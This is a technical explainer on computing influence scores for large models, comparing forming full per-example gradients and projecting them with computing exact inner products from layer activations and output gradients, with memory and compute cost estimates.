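# Forming Full Gradients or Projecting Them from Activations When Computing Influence Scores for Large Models

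## What influence scores need from per-example gradients

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples made a machine-learning model behave as it does. One of its main tools is the influence score, which estimates how much a given model output would change if a given example were missing from the training data. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled data or to learn which documents contributed to a particular sentence from a language model. The output or behaviour they want to explain is called the query.

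The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. This is impractical for every document in a large language model's corpus, so influence scores use derivatives to estimate the effect without retraining. Most scalable versions need a separate gradient for every training example. This per-example gradient is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to all the parameters, before any averaging over a batch. It has one entry per model parameter, so it can have billions of entries, and a pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of examples. Much of the engineering in the field therefore concerns whether to compute these gradients in full at all.

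### From retraining to a product of gradients

The formula comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning. Their derivation starts from a model whose p parameters θ minimise the average loss over N training examples. Give one example x a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes the average loss plus ε times the loss on x. The minimum moves slightly. At the new minimum the total gradient is again zero, and expanding that condition around the old parameters, to first order, gives

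H Δθ + ε ∇L(x) = 0, and so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, and H, the Hessian, is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing x from the training set amounts to setting ε = −1/N. The loss on a query q then rises by about 1/N times

influence(x, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

The influence score is the query gradient times the inverse curvature times the training gradient. A large positive value means that the training example x helped the model with the query. Koh and Liang add a minus sign because they track how the query's loss changes when x gains weight. The quantity differentiated for the query can be something other than a loss. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-probability of a chosen completion after a chosen prompt.

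In practice, one can multiply the query gradient by H⁻¹ first and then take the inner product of the result with each training gradient. This order limits the difficult multiplication by H⁻¹ to once per query, but it still requires all N training gradients.

Without H⁻¹, the formula reduces to the inner product of two gradients. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the same quantity by following training step by step. One step of stochastic gradient descent on x, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −η ∇L(x). To first order, this lowers the query's loss by η ∇L(q) · ∇L(x). The paper's score, TracIn, sums these reductions over all the steps that used x. On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate for a step correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss, so the linearisation itself introduces little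 error there.

Replaying every step of a long training run is impractical, so in practice TracIn sums the inner products over a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this shortcut may reduce accuracy. Common practice is to use only the last checkpoint, which is how *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes GradDot. Its variant GradCos also divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, so that outliers with very large gradients do not dominate every ranking.

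It is not settled whether the last checkpoint is enough. In the digit experiment, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the full TracIn score better than the last one, since gradients shrink as the loss flattens. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, used TracIn as a baseline on image and text classifiers and saw little improvement from adding checkpoints. Each additional checkpoint requires computing gradients over the whole dataset again, which explains much of GradDot's appeal.

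### Curvature, damping and EK-FAC

Leaving out the curvature can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training set appears to help with a 7 in the test set, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the inner product of two images. Many of the training 7s were actually harmful. The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves along each direction in parameter space, and its inverse gives more weight to directions with less curvature. Preconditioning means multiplying a gradient by an approximate inverse of the curvature before taking inner products.

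If a network is not at a minimum, its Hessian H can have zero or negative eigenvalues. With a zero eigenvalue, H has no inverse, and with a negative one, the derivation no longer holds because it assumes a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue. Koh and Liang added 0.01 for a small convolutional network that had not converged, and their predicted changes in loss still correlated at 0.86 with the measured ones. Grosse and colleagues also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is computed by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues, so their scores use (G + λI)⁻¹.

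With that substitution, the score approximates the response of a model that stays close to its final weights, and no longer that of a model retrained without x. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that damping also scales the contribution of a direction with eigenvalue λ_j by λ_j / (λ_j + λ), so directions of small curvature nearly drop out of the score. Choe, Ahn and colleagues take this as a reason to think that a score can remain useful without part of the gradient.

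The matrix is also too large to store, let alone invert, because it has p² entries and p is in the billions. Koh and Liang avoided forming it by using an iterative solver, but such solvers can need thousands of steps per query, and each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the matrix with an approximation that can be inverted directly. It treats the layers as independent of one another, and within each layer it treats the incoming activations as independent of the loss gradients at the output. The curvature of a layer with N_i inputs and N_o outputs then reduces to two smaller matrices of second moments, an N_i × N_i matrix for the activations and an N_o × N_o matrix for the output gradients. Their eigenvectors combine in pairs to give the eigenvectors of the layer's approximate curvature.

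*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced EK-FAC as an aid to training. EK-FAC keeps those eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue by setting it to the mean square of the gradients along its eigenvector. It preconditions a layer's gradient by rotating it into this basis, dividing each entry by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotating it back. For a layer with equal input and output widths, the stored matrices take three times as much memory as the weights. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Once the inverse took little compute, the training gradients became the bottleneck.

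### Testing whether a score is right

The most direct test of an influence score is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, training again, and comparing the change in the query's loss with the predicted change. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and found a close match. Larger models take more compute to retrain, and removing a single example changes so little that training noise can hide the effect. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this by replaying the same training run without one sequence, with dropout off and numerical precision raised so that small differences remain visible. They do this for 50 of 512 training sequences and correlate the measured changes with the scores.

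Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a test that removes many examples at once. One trains a separate model on each of a set of random, equal-sized subsets of the training data. For each subset, the predicted output on a query is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs, averaged over queries. A value of 1 would mean that the scores rank the subsets perfectly. The test covers all the scores, large and small, but it assumes that influences are additive, and a stable estimate requires between 100 and 500 retrained models.

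Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that both tests are infeasible for the pretraining of a large language model. They measure a tail-patch score instead. Starting from the finished model, they take one more training step on a single example that the method ranks highly, and record how much the probability of the queried output rises. They average this over the ten top-ranked examples and over all queries. The score has the advantage of needing no retraining, but it checks only the top of the ranking. It also measures an example's effect when the model sees it again after training, which may differ from its effect the first time.

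### Why ordinary training does not supply the gradients

Although training already computes gradients on every example, saving them along the way doesn't work. Looking at a single linear layer, the kind that holds most of a transformer's parameters, helps explain why.

The layer has a weight matrix W with N_o rows and N_i columns. At token t of an example it receives the activation a_t, a vector of N_i numbers, and produces z_t = W a_t. Let g_t be the derivative of the example's loss with respect to z_t. Backpropagation computes g_t in any case, since the earlier layers depend on it. Now take the weight in row r and column c. At every token it multiplies entry c of a_t and adds the result to entry r of z_t, and it affects the loss in no other way. By the chain rule, its derivative is entry r of g_t times entry c of a_t, summed over the T tokens. Writing this for all the weights at once gives

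∂L/∂W = g_1 a_1ᵀ + g_2 a_2ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ.

Each term is the outer product of a column vector and a row vector, which together determine every entry of the N_o × N_i matrix. Garima and colleagues used the single-input case, where the gradient has rank 1. With T tokens, the rank is at most T.

Because the identity is exact, an example's activations and output gradients, called its factors, contain all the information in its weight gradient. They often take less space, since they hold T(N_i + N_o) numbers and the gradient holds N_i N_o. In a layer 4,096 wide on both sides, a 512-token example has about 4.2 million numbers in its factors and 16.8 million in its gradient. The two are the same size at 2,048 tokens, and the factors are larger for longer examples.

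In training, the software processes a batch of b examples together, computing the sum above over all bT tokens in one matrix multiplication. The result is a single N_o × N_i matrix, which is all the optimiser needs, but the contributions of individual examples can't be recovered from it. Two examples with opposite gradients would cancel to zero, even if each mattered a great deal to some query. Keeping the examples' gradients separate takes no more multiplications than summing them, but it requires memory for b matrices instead of one. Running the examples one at a time avoids this but leaves much of the graphics processor (GPU) idle.

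The influence formula of Koh and Liang also needs every gradient at the same final parameters, whereas training computes each example's gradient at the parameters of that step. The formula therefore requires a fresh pass over the data after training. Gradients saved during training would suit TracIn better. Software for the fresh pass can have the framework compute separate gradients, as the library of Park and colleagues does, or it can capture the factors a_t and g_t. Liu and colleagues capture the factors with hooks, small functions that the framework calls during the backward pass to copy a_t and g_t for each example.

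### Four separate costs

Every method that uses gradients must first run a forward and backward pass, which produces the factors of each example's gradient. Over an entire corpus, this amounts to roughly one epoch of training, which Choe and colleagues estimate often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model.

The next step is to form the full gradient by multiplying the factors together, which gives one number for every parameter. Memory limits this step. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one example's gradient takes 16 GB in half precision (two bytes per number). A GPU with 141 GB of memory could hold the model and seven such gradients, with little room left for the computation itself.

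The third source of overhead is compressing the gradient to a smaller number of values, k. This is usually done by random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a random matrix that roughly preserves inner products. With a dense matrix, this takes k multiplications per parameter, whereas the forward and backward pass takes about three per parameter for each token. With k in the thousands and examples of a few hundred tokens, the projection therefore needs more multiplications, which is consistent with Choe and colleagues' observation that it usually takes more computation than backpropagation.

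The last choice is whether to store training gradients or recompute them. A gradient store, a set of compressed training gradients on disk, lets later queries reuse the work. Without one, each new query or batch of queries requires another pass over the training data. Full gradients are impractical to store. Grosse and colleagues note that reading them from disk is slower than recomputing them. The corpus that Chang and colleagues searched has 365 million examples, and at 16 GB each, their gradients would fill almost six exabytes.

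### What "on the fly" can mean

Three different economies go by the phrase "on the fly", and they act on different items in this bill.

For a model of 300 million parameters and gradients projected to k = 1,024 dimensions, Park and colleagues calculate that the projection matrix would take more than a terabyte. Their GPU code avoids storing the matrix by generating its pseudo-random entries as they are needed. This saves memory only on the matrix. The method still projects full gradients, so each gradient has to be formed in memory before the code can compress it.

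Compression can also happen before the full gradient is formed. Choe and colleagues multiply each a_t by a small matrix P_a and each g_t by another, P_g, and combine only the shortened vectors. This method, called factor projection, never stores the full weight gradient in memory.

Influence scores can also be computed without storing the training gradients. The software holds the query gradients in memory, computes each training gradient, takes its inner products with the query gradients, and discards it. Grosse and colleagues do this with unprojected training gradients. Liu and colleagues' library can score gradients as it captures them or save them for later.

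Any of these is possible without the others. Park and colleagues generate the matrix as they go but form every gradient in full. Choe and colleagues never form the gradient, but they save its compressed version to disk for later queries, so their scoring is not "on the fly" in the way that Grosse and colleagues' scoring is.

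## Forming the full gradient and then projecting it

Full-gradient projection is the older way to compress per-example gradients. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues trace it to a 2016 method for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. Its best-known modern form is TRAK, a scoring method and software library by Park and colleagues.

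The software runs one example through the model and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter tensor. It flattens these derivatives and joins them into a single vector g of p numbers, the materialised gradient. Then it multiplies g by a random matrix P with k rows and p columns. The product Pg has only k numbers, and the software can discard g. It must use the same P for all training examples and queries, because inner products between vectors from different projections are meaningless.

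The curvature shrinks along with the gradients. Suppose the parameters can move only along the k rows of P, so that Δθ = Pᵀα for some vector α of k numbers. Substituting this into the condition H Δθ + ε ∇L(x) = 0 and multiplying by P gives (PHPᵀ)α = −ε P∇L(x). The influence score then becomes

influence_P(x, q) = (P∇L(q))ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L(x)).

The matrix to invert is now k × k. Computing it from H would still be awkward, so the usual approach, described by Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) in *GRASS*, is to replace H with the average of ggᵀ over the training set, an approximation called the Fisher information matrix. Its projected version is the average of (Pg)(Pg)ᵀ, which needs only the compressed gradients. With k = 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 MB in single precision (four bytes per number). TRAK repeats the procedure on several trained models, with a different random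 matrix for each.

### What a random projection preserves

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma justifies discarding nearly all of g. For any n points and any ε between 0 and 1, it guarantees a map into k = O(ε⁻² ln n) dimensions that keeps the distance between every pair of points within a factor of 1 ± ε. This k does not depend on the original dimension p, so a larger model does not need a larger k. It also grows slowly with the number of points. Going from a million examples to a billion raises ln n from 13.8 to 20.7, which increases k by about half. Fandina, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2022), in *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster*, note that this k is optimal up to a constant factor.

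A random matrix can achieve this. Let the entries of a k × p matrix A be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so that the map takes each g to Ag/√k. Each entry of Ag is a random weighted sum of the entries of g, and its mean square is the squared length of g. The squared length of Ag/√k is the average of k such squares, so it is correct on average, with a typical relative error of √(2/k). The chance of exceeding any fixed relative error falls exponentially as k grows. Because the map is linear, the distance between two projected points is the length of their projected difference, and n points have fewer than n² differences. If the chance of a bad error on each difference is below 1/n³, the chance of a bad error on any of them is below 1/n. Entries of +1 and −1 chosen by coin flips work as well as normal ones.

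Influence scores use inner products, and the lemma covers distances. The two are related by the identity

u · v = (‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖²) / 4,

so a projection that preserves lengths also approximately preserves inner products. But the error is proportional to ‖u‖‖v‖, the product of the two lengths, and not to the inner product itself. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error is ‖u‖‖v‖/√k. With k = 4,096, this is an error of about 0.016 in the cosine of the angle between them. It makes little difference to a pair whose true cosine is 0.5, but it can swamp a pair whose true cosine is 0.01. Halving the error takes four times as many dimensions. The lemma also gives no direct guarantee for scores that include the inverse curvature, as Hu and colleagues point out.

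### Memory and arithmetic

For a batch of b examples, the full gradients form a b × p matrix, which the method multiplies by the p × k transpose of P. It stores bp numbers for the gradients and kp for the projection matrix, and performs bkp multiplications.

Two of the three multiplications that each token requires per parameter occur in the backward pass. One passes the error signal to the previous layer, and the other computes the weight's derivative. The backward pass for an example of T tokens therefore takes 2T multiplications per parameter, while projecting the gradient takes k. At k = 4,096, projecting the gradient of a 512-token example takes four times as many multiplications as the backward pass. The two take the same number at 2,048 tokens, and the projection takes fewer for longer examples.

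The projection matrix is the bigger obstacle. For a model with 8 billion parameters and k = 4,096, it has 33 trillion entries, which take 131 TB in single precision. Rounding k down to 4,000 gives 128 TB, the figure Choe and colleagues give. Holding the matrix would take more than 900 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. Storing each +1 or −1 as a single bit would still take 4 TB. Each materialised gradient takes another 32 GB in single precision, and each projection takes 33 trillion multiplications.

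### TRAK and the matrix that nobody stores

TRAK can do without a stored matrix because a pseudo-random number generator started from the same seed produces the same entries every time.

TRAK's source code includes several projectors that exploit this to different degrees. The simplest generates the whole matrix and keeps it in memory. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million parameters, this takes 96 GB at k = 2,048, the default in TRAK's *API reference*, and a comment in the code warns users not to choose this version. Another projector generates 100 rows of P at a time, multiplies the gradients by them, then overwrites them with the next 100. This is manageable for ResNet-18, but 100 rows take 3.2 TB for a model with 8 billion parameters. The version meant for regular use passes the gradients to a custom GPU kernel, which does not store even a block of the matrix. According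 to the code's documentation, the block-by-block version is significantly slower and uses more memory than the kernel version.

Later papers give different accounts of what this kernel computes. Hu and colleagues write that TRAK's official implementation uses the fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, a structured projection whose arithmetic grows as p log p instead of kp. But in the TRAK paper, Park and colleagues describe a dense matrix of independent normal or ±1 entries, and the library's code offers only those two options. The name of the kernel's package, fast_jl, probably caused the confusion. PyPI's *fast jl* page describes the package as "Fast random projections on GPU". The kernel is fast because of how it uses the hardware, and it still performs bkp multiplications.

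TRAK therefore removes the kp term from the memory and leaves the other two requirements unchanged. The gradients are the harder limit for a language model. The kernel can process up to 32 gradients at once on an A100, which has at most 80 GB of memory, but 32 gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill 512 GB even in half precision. The library lets users restrict the calculation to chosen parameters, which is one way to fit a large model in memory. TRAIS Lab's *Random Projection*, the documentation of the dattri attribution library, also lists the kernel as an option, with the same batch limits.

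### Fast transforms

Ailon and Chazelle's fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform reduces the arithmetic. If the entries of g were all about the same size, a small random sample of them would be enough to estimate its length. But real vectors may have a few dominant entries, which a small sample would usually miss. The transform therefore spreads the vector's magnitude across its entries before sampling them, in three steps.

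1. It flips the sign of each entry of g at random.
2. It multiplies the result by a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. This preserves the vector's length and, with high probability, leaves no entry much larger than the rest.
3. It multiplies the result by a k × p random matrix that is almost entirely zeros.

The Hadamard step is fast because the software can compute the product without writing out the matrix, using log₂ p rounds of p additions and subtractions each. For 8 billion parameters, padded with zeros to the next power of two, this takes 33 rounds and about 280 billion operations. The dense projection takes more than 100 times as many. The final step adds on the order of k ln² n operations, which is less than a million for k = 4,096 and a million examples, ignoring constants. Fandina and colleagues proved that an even sparser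 matrix suffices for the final step, but the Hadamard step accounts for nearly all the operations for gradients of this length.

These counts do not translate directly into running time, since GPUs are built for dense multiplication. The transform also does not reduce the memory the gradients take, because it mixes all the entries of g and so needs the whole gradient in memory before it can start.

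### Forward-mode products and Arnoldi influence functions

Schioppa and colleagues compute Pg without forming the gradient g. Each entry of Pg is the inner product of g with one row of P, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters move in the direction of that row. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate directly. As the example passes through the network, the software computes each activation's rate of change in that direction, and finally the loss's. A batch of b examples yields b numbers per direction, without forming a b × p matrix.

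This method requires one pass for each of the k rows. In a linear layer, each pass multiplies the activation by the weights, the activation's rate of change by the weights, and the activation by the layer's part of the direction. That makes about three multiplications per parameter per token, as many as an ordinary forward and backward pass. Projecting to 4,096 values this way would therefore take about as much compute as 4,096 training passes over the example. Once the gradient is in memory, the dense projection of a 512-token example takes less compute than three training passes.

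Such a method is practical only with a small k, so the choice of directions matters more. Schioppa and colleagues use the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, which they find by Arnoldi iteration. The procedure starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by H, computing each product without forming H. After each multiplication, it removes the components along the earlier vectors. This produces perpendicular directions, 200 in their experiments, and a small matrix that describes how H acts on them. The eigenvectors of the small matrix give approximate eigenvectors of H. With these as the rows of P, PHPᵀ is diagonal, and preconditioning means dividing each of the k numbers by the corresponding eigenvalue.

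They compared Arnoldi with random directions on a translation model, after scrambling the target sentences of 256 out of 4,096 training pairs. To find the scrambled pairs, they used self-influence, the influence score of an example on itself, which tends to be high for outliers. With 20 directions, Arnoldi reached an average precision of 54.4 out of 100, and random directions reached 28.0. On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, however, random directions did slightly better. They suggest that curvature may matter less for some models and tasks.

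A small k made it practical to score very large datasets. With 10 directions, a 16-core TPU (Google's machine-learning chip) scored 2.2 million sentence pairs an hour, so a corpus of 100 million pairs would take about two days. Finding the directions for the largest model tested, a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, took 15 hours on a four-core TPU.

The projection matrix still takes memory. A program could regenerate random rows one at a time from a seed, but it has to compute eigenvectors and store them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 rows would take 3.2 TB. Choe and colleagues point out that TRAK solves only the memory problem of the matrix, and Arnoldi only that of the gradients.

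### Making the gradient smaller first

All three resource requirements are proportional to p, so another way to reduce them is to differentiate with respect to fewer parameters. Using only the last few layers is common, but it can discard the signal. When Schioppa and colleagues restricted the translation experiment to the last three decoder layers, Arnoldi's average precision fell from 54.4 to 28.5.

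*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reduces p by freezing the model and training only low-rank adapters (LoRA), pairs of small matrices added to its linear layers. The method is meant to pick, from a large pool of instruction-following examples, the ones that will most improve a chosen skill. For Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, the adapters have less than 2% as many parameters as the model. LESS trains them on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saves a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint, it computes each example's adapter gradient and projects it to 8,192 dimensions with TRAK's kernel. Both *LESS* and *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describe the projection matrix as having independent ±1 entries, a description consistent with TRAK's code.

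With this saving, the projection now takes less computation than running the model forward and backward on any example longer than about 80 tokens. The projection takes 8,192 multiplications for each adapter parameter, or at most about 164 for each parameter of the whole model. Running the model takes about two multiplications per parameter for each token, even though frozen weights need no derivatives of their own. On a pool of 270,000 examples, computing and projecting the gradients at all four checkpoints took 48 hours on one A100, and the compressed gradients filled 17.7 GB. Training on the 5% of examples that LESS ranked highest gave an average score of 49.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for a random 5% and 49.6 for the entire pool.

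LESS still forms each adapter gradient in full, and it also needs the warm-up training. When Xia and colleagues selected data with gradients from the original Llama-2-7B instead, the average dropped to 46.2, almost the same as for random selection. The scores also cover only the adapters, so they can help with choosing fine-tuning data but do not trace an output back to the documents that shaped the frozen weights.

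Researchers can cover all the weights by projecting the gradient of one weight matrix at a time. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, did this for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, whose full gradient takes 4.7 GB. They gave each of its 113 weight matrices a separate random projection, again through TRAK's kernel, and joined the results into one vector. They divided the k dimensions among the matrices in proportion to their size.

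This is equivalent to using a large P that is zero outside 113 blocks. In this model, the blocks contain about 1/55 of the entries of a full P with the same k, which reduces the multiplications by the same factor. Memory use can also fall if the software projects each weight matrix's gradient as soon as the backward pass produces it and then discards it. The largest of these gradients, for the embedding layer, has 103 million entries and takes about 0.4 GB per example. If most of the full gradient's length is in a few matrices that received a small share of the dimensions, the inner products will be noisier than with a single projection of the same k. The method still has to form the complete gradient of each weight matrix for each example.

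### What a full gradient makes possible

Despite these drawbacks, forming the full gradient is the more general approach. TRAK's code flattens a collection of named parameter tensors, whatever layers they came from. The approach works for any parameters that a framework can differentiate with respect to for a single example, including those in embeddings, biases, normalisation layers and unusual custom layers. A method that works from a layer's factors needs a hand-written rule for each type of layer, specifying how the layer combines them.

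Forming the full gradient also allows any projection matrix P, whether dense, sparse, structured like the fast transform, or made of eigenvectors, as in Arnoldi influence functions. Factor projection requires P to be a product of one matrix for the activations and another for the output gradients, and most matrices do not have that form.

A full gradient can also be changed before it is compressed, and LESS depends on this. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradient, entry by entry, by the square root of a running average of its square. To predict what a training step on an example would do, Xia and colleagues compute this update for each training example and project it instead of the raw gradient. The update requires squaring each entry of g separately, so the entries must be computed before the projection mixes them.

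## Computing exact scores from activations without forming the gradient

The Adam update needs the individual entries of the gradient, but some calculations don't. For a linear layer, the software can compute the inner product of two gradients, which is a single number, exactly from the two examples' factors without forming either weight gradient.

Take a training example with activations a_t and output gradients g_t, and a query with activations a′_s and output gradients g′_s. In each weight gradient, the entry in row r and column c is the sum over tokens of entry r of the output gradient times entry c of the activation. The inner product multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results over all r and c. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of tokens (t, s). In each term, the activations depend only on c and the output gradients only on r, so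 the two sums separate into two ordinary inner products:

⟨∇L(x), ∇L(q)⟩ = Σ_t Σ_s (a_t · a′_s)(g_t · g′_s), for one layer.

For each layer, the software fills one T × T table with the inner products of activations and another with those of output gradients. It multiplies the tables entry by entry, sums the products, and then adds up the sums from all the layers. A pair of tokens contributes a large positive amount if its two inner products are large in magnitude and have the same sign, for example when the layer received similar activations at both tokens and the two output gradients point in similar directions. Apart from rounding, the result equals the inner product of the materialised gradients.

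### Gradient norms and ghost clipping

The idea began with the length of a gradient, the square root of its inner product with itself. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, wanted these lengths for importance sampling, which picks training examples with large gradients more often. His networks had one input vector per example instead of one per token, so the double sum has a single term, and the squared length of a layer's gradient is ‖a‖²‖g‖². For a layer 4,096 wide on both sides, this takes about 8,000 multiplications per example, compared with 16.8 million to form the gradient. The usual alternative at the time was to run backpropagation on one example at a time. Goodfellow notes that this roughly doubles the number of operations and is slower still in practice, because it loses the speed of batched matrix multiplication.

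Differential privacy increased demand for the trick. Differentially private training scales down any per-example gradient longer than a set limit, then adds noise to the sum, so that no single record can affect the model much. This requires the length of every example's gradient. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) extended Goodfellow's formula to sequences by deriving the double sum over tokens for the case where both examples are the same. Its method is called ghost clipping because it never forms the per-example gradients. After computing the lengths, it multiplies each example's loss by the right scaling factor and gets the sum of the scaled gradients directly from a second backward pass, which influence scores do not need.

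The largest savings were in GPT-2's embedding layer, which has about 50,000 × 768 weights. Its gradients for ten examples take about 1.5 GB. An embedding layer is a linear layer whose input is a vector with a 1 at the current token's position and zeros elsewhere, so the inner product of two activations is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. For a full context of 1,024 tokens, the two tables of inner products hold 2.1 million numbers and the gradient holds about 38 million, or about 18 times as many, although Li and colleagues put the saving at a factor of at least 22. Fine-tuning examples are usually shorter, which increases the saving.

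On sequences of 100 tokens, ghost clipping used about a third as much memory as Opacus, a privacy library that forms every per-example gradient. On a 24 GB GPU, Opacus could not fit even one example for GPT-2-large, the largest model tested. An earlier method that forms the gradients one layer at a time did fit, but ghost clipping processed about 10% more examples per second.

### Inner products during training

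*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) brought the technique to data attribution under the name "ghost dot-product". The paper scores examples using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff by averaging what each player adds to every possible group of the others. It applies the rule to each training step, where the players are the examples in the batch and the payoff is the change in a query's loss. To first order, an example's share is the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with the query's. Summing these shares over training gives the idealised TracIn score, which Garima and colleagues had considered impractical to compute by replaying every step.

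The method adds the query to the training batch and runs one backward pass on the sum of all the losses. An example's loss does not depend on the layer outputs of the other examples, so this pass gives each example the same g_t as a separate pass would. The software then computes the inner products from the factors and reuses them for the ordinary parameter update. The direct method needs a separate backward pass for every example in the batch.

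Wang and colleagues tested this while training GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, on a single A100. Training with first-order scores took about as long as ordinary training and was more than 30 times faster than training with separately computed gradients. A second-order version, which also accounts for interactions between examples in the same batch, roughly doubled the training time. After they removed the examples with negative scores from a subset of about 10 billion tokens, a new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. The main limitation is that the method needs the queries before training starts. For later queries, they suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints.

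The factors of a batch can also give the gradient inner product for every pair of examples in it. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) uses these inner products to measure how much each example's gradient stands out from the others. On GPT-2, this measurement lengthened a training step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds.

The overhead can be larger. Liu and colleagues used their library, dattri-LLM, to filter data while fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B. At each step, it scores a batch of eight examples against one example of the target task and removes the lower-scoring half from the update. Filtering increased the time per step from 89 to 146 milliseconds. A purpose-built implementation of the same filter took 154 milliseconds per step, partly because it runs an additional forward pass.

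All of these scores treat the parameter update as a sum of gradients, which is true of stochastic gradient descent but not of Adam. Adam's update depends on the square of each gradient entry, which cannot be computed from the token-pair inner products. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore approximates the update as a linear combination of the current gradient and the optimiser's stored averages, so that the ghost computation works again. This method processed 87.85 examples per second, compared with 25.58 for a version that forms the gradients, and its scores correlated above 0.99 with the measured contributions. The paper also tests scores that assume plain gradient descent, and reports correlations of about 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. Either figure suggests that an exact inner product can still be a poor score if it is computed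 for the wrong optimiser.

### When forming the gradient is cheaper

The double sum has T² terms, so long sequences require a lot of computation. Suppose the software must compute every inner product between a batch of B_1 training examples and a batch of B_2 queries, all T tokens long. If it works from the factors, it repeats the double sum for each of the B_1B_2 pairs. If it forms the gradients, it builds each gradient once, and each pair then takes only one pass over N_iN_o entries. The table gives the leading terms for one layer, following Liu and colleagues, with two cases worked out for 512 tokens and a layer 4,096 wide on both sides.

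| | From factors | From materialised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | B_1B_2T²(N_i + N_o) | (B_1 + B_2)TN_iN_o + B_1B_2N_iN_o |
| Numbers held | (B_1 + B_2)T(N_i + N_o) | (B_1 + B_2)N_iN_o |
| Multiplications, one example and one query | 2.1 billion | 17.2 billion |
| Multiplications, 64 examples and 64 queries | 8.8 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

For a single pair, computing the score from the factors takes an eighth as many multiplications as forming the gradients. For 64 examples and 64 queries, it takes more than seven times as many, because each gradient is formed once and used in 64 comparisons. With very large batches of both examples and queries, the multiplications needed to form the gradients become negligible per pair, and forming them takes fewer multiplications overall for any sequence longer than about 45 tokens. With one query and many training examples, which is common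 in attribution, the two methods take the same number of multiplications at about 2,048 tokens.

Memory has its own threshold. By the second row of the table, an example's factors are smaller than its gradient when

T < N_iN_o / (N_i + N_o).

For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, the threshold is 16.8 million divided by 8,192, or 2,048 tokens. In general, it lies between half the layer's smaller width and that full width, so widening the output alone cannot raise it above the input width.

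Projection greatly lowers the threshold. If the software first shortens each activation and each output gradient to 64 numbers, the formula gives 64 × 64 / 128, or 32 tokens. Shortening both by a factor of 64 leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so the factors become 64 times smaller while the gradient becomes 64² = 4,096 times smaller. At 512 tokens, the unprojected factors are a quarter of the size of the gradient, but the projected factors hold 65,536 numbers and the 64 × 64 gradient only 4,096. For sequences of ordinary length, it is therefore better to leave unprojected gradients as factors and to combine projected factors into a small matrix straight away.

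However, a store of unprojected factors would still be too large to be practical. In a model with 8 billion parameters made up of such layers, the factors of a 512-token example take about 4 GB in half precision, instead of 16 GB for the full gradient. The factors for the 365 million examples that Chang and colleagues searched would take about 1.5 exabytes. The exact method is mainly useful when the queries are already known, because the software can then discard each example's factors after scoring it.

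The T × T tables still need memory for 2T² numbers per pair if the software holds both at once. Li and colleagues point out that a program could avoid storing the full tables, but this would take more running time and probably require custom GPU code to be fast. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) treats memory use as the main obstacle to private training on long contexts. For each example, the best exact methods need memory that grows with the square of the layer width or of the context length, whichever is smaller. The paper proposes a randomised form of clipping instead.

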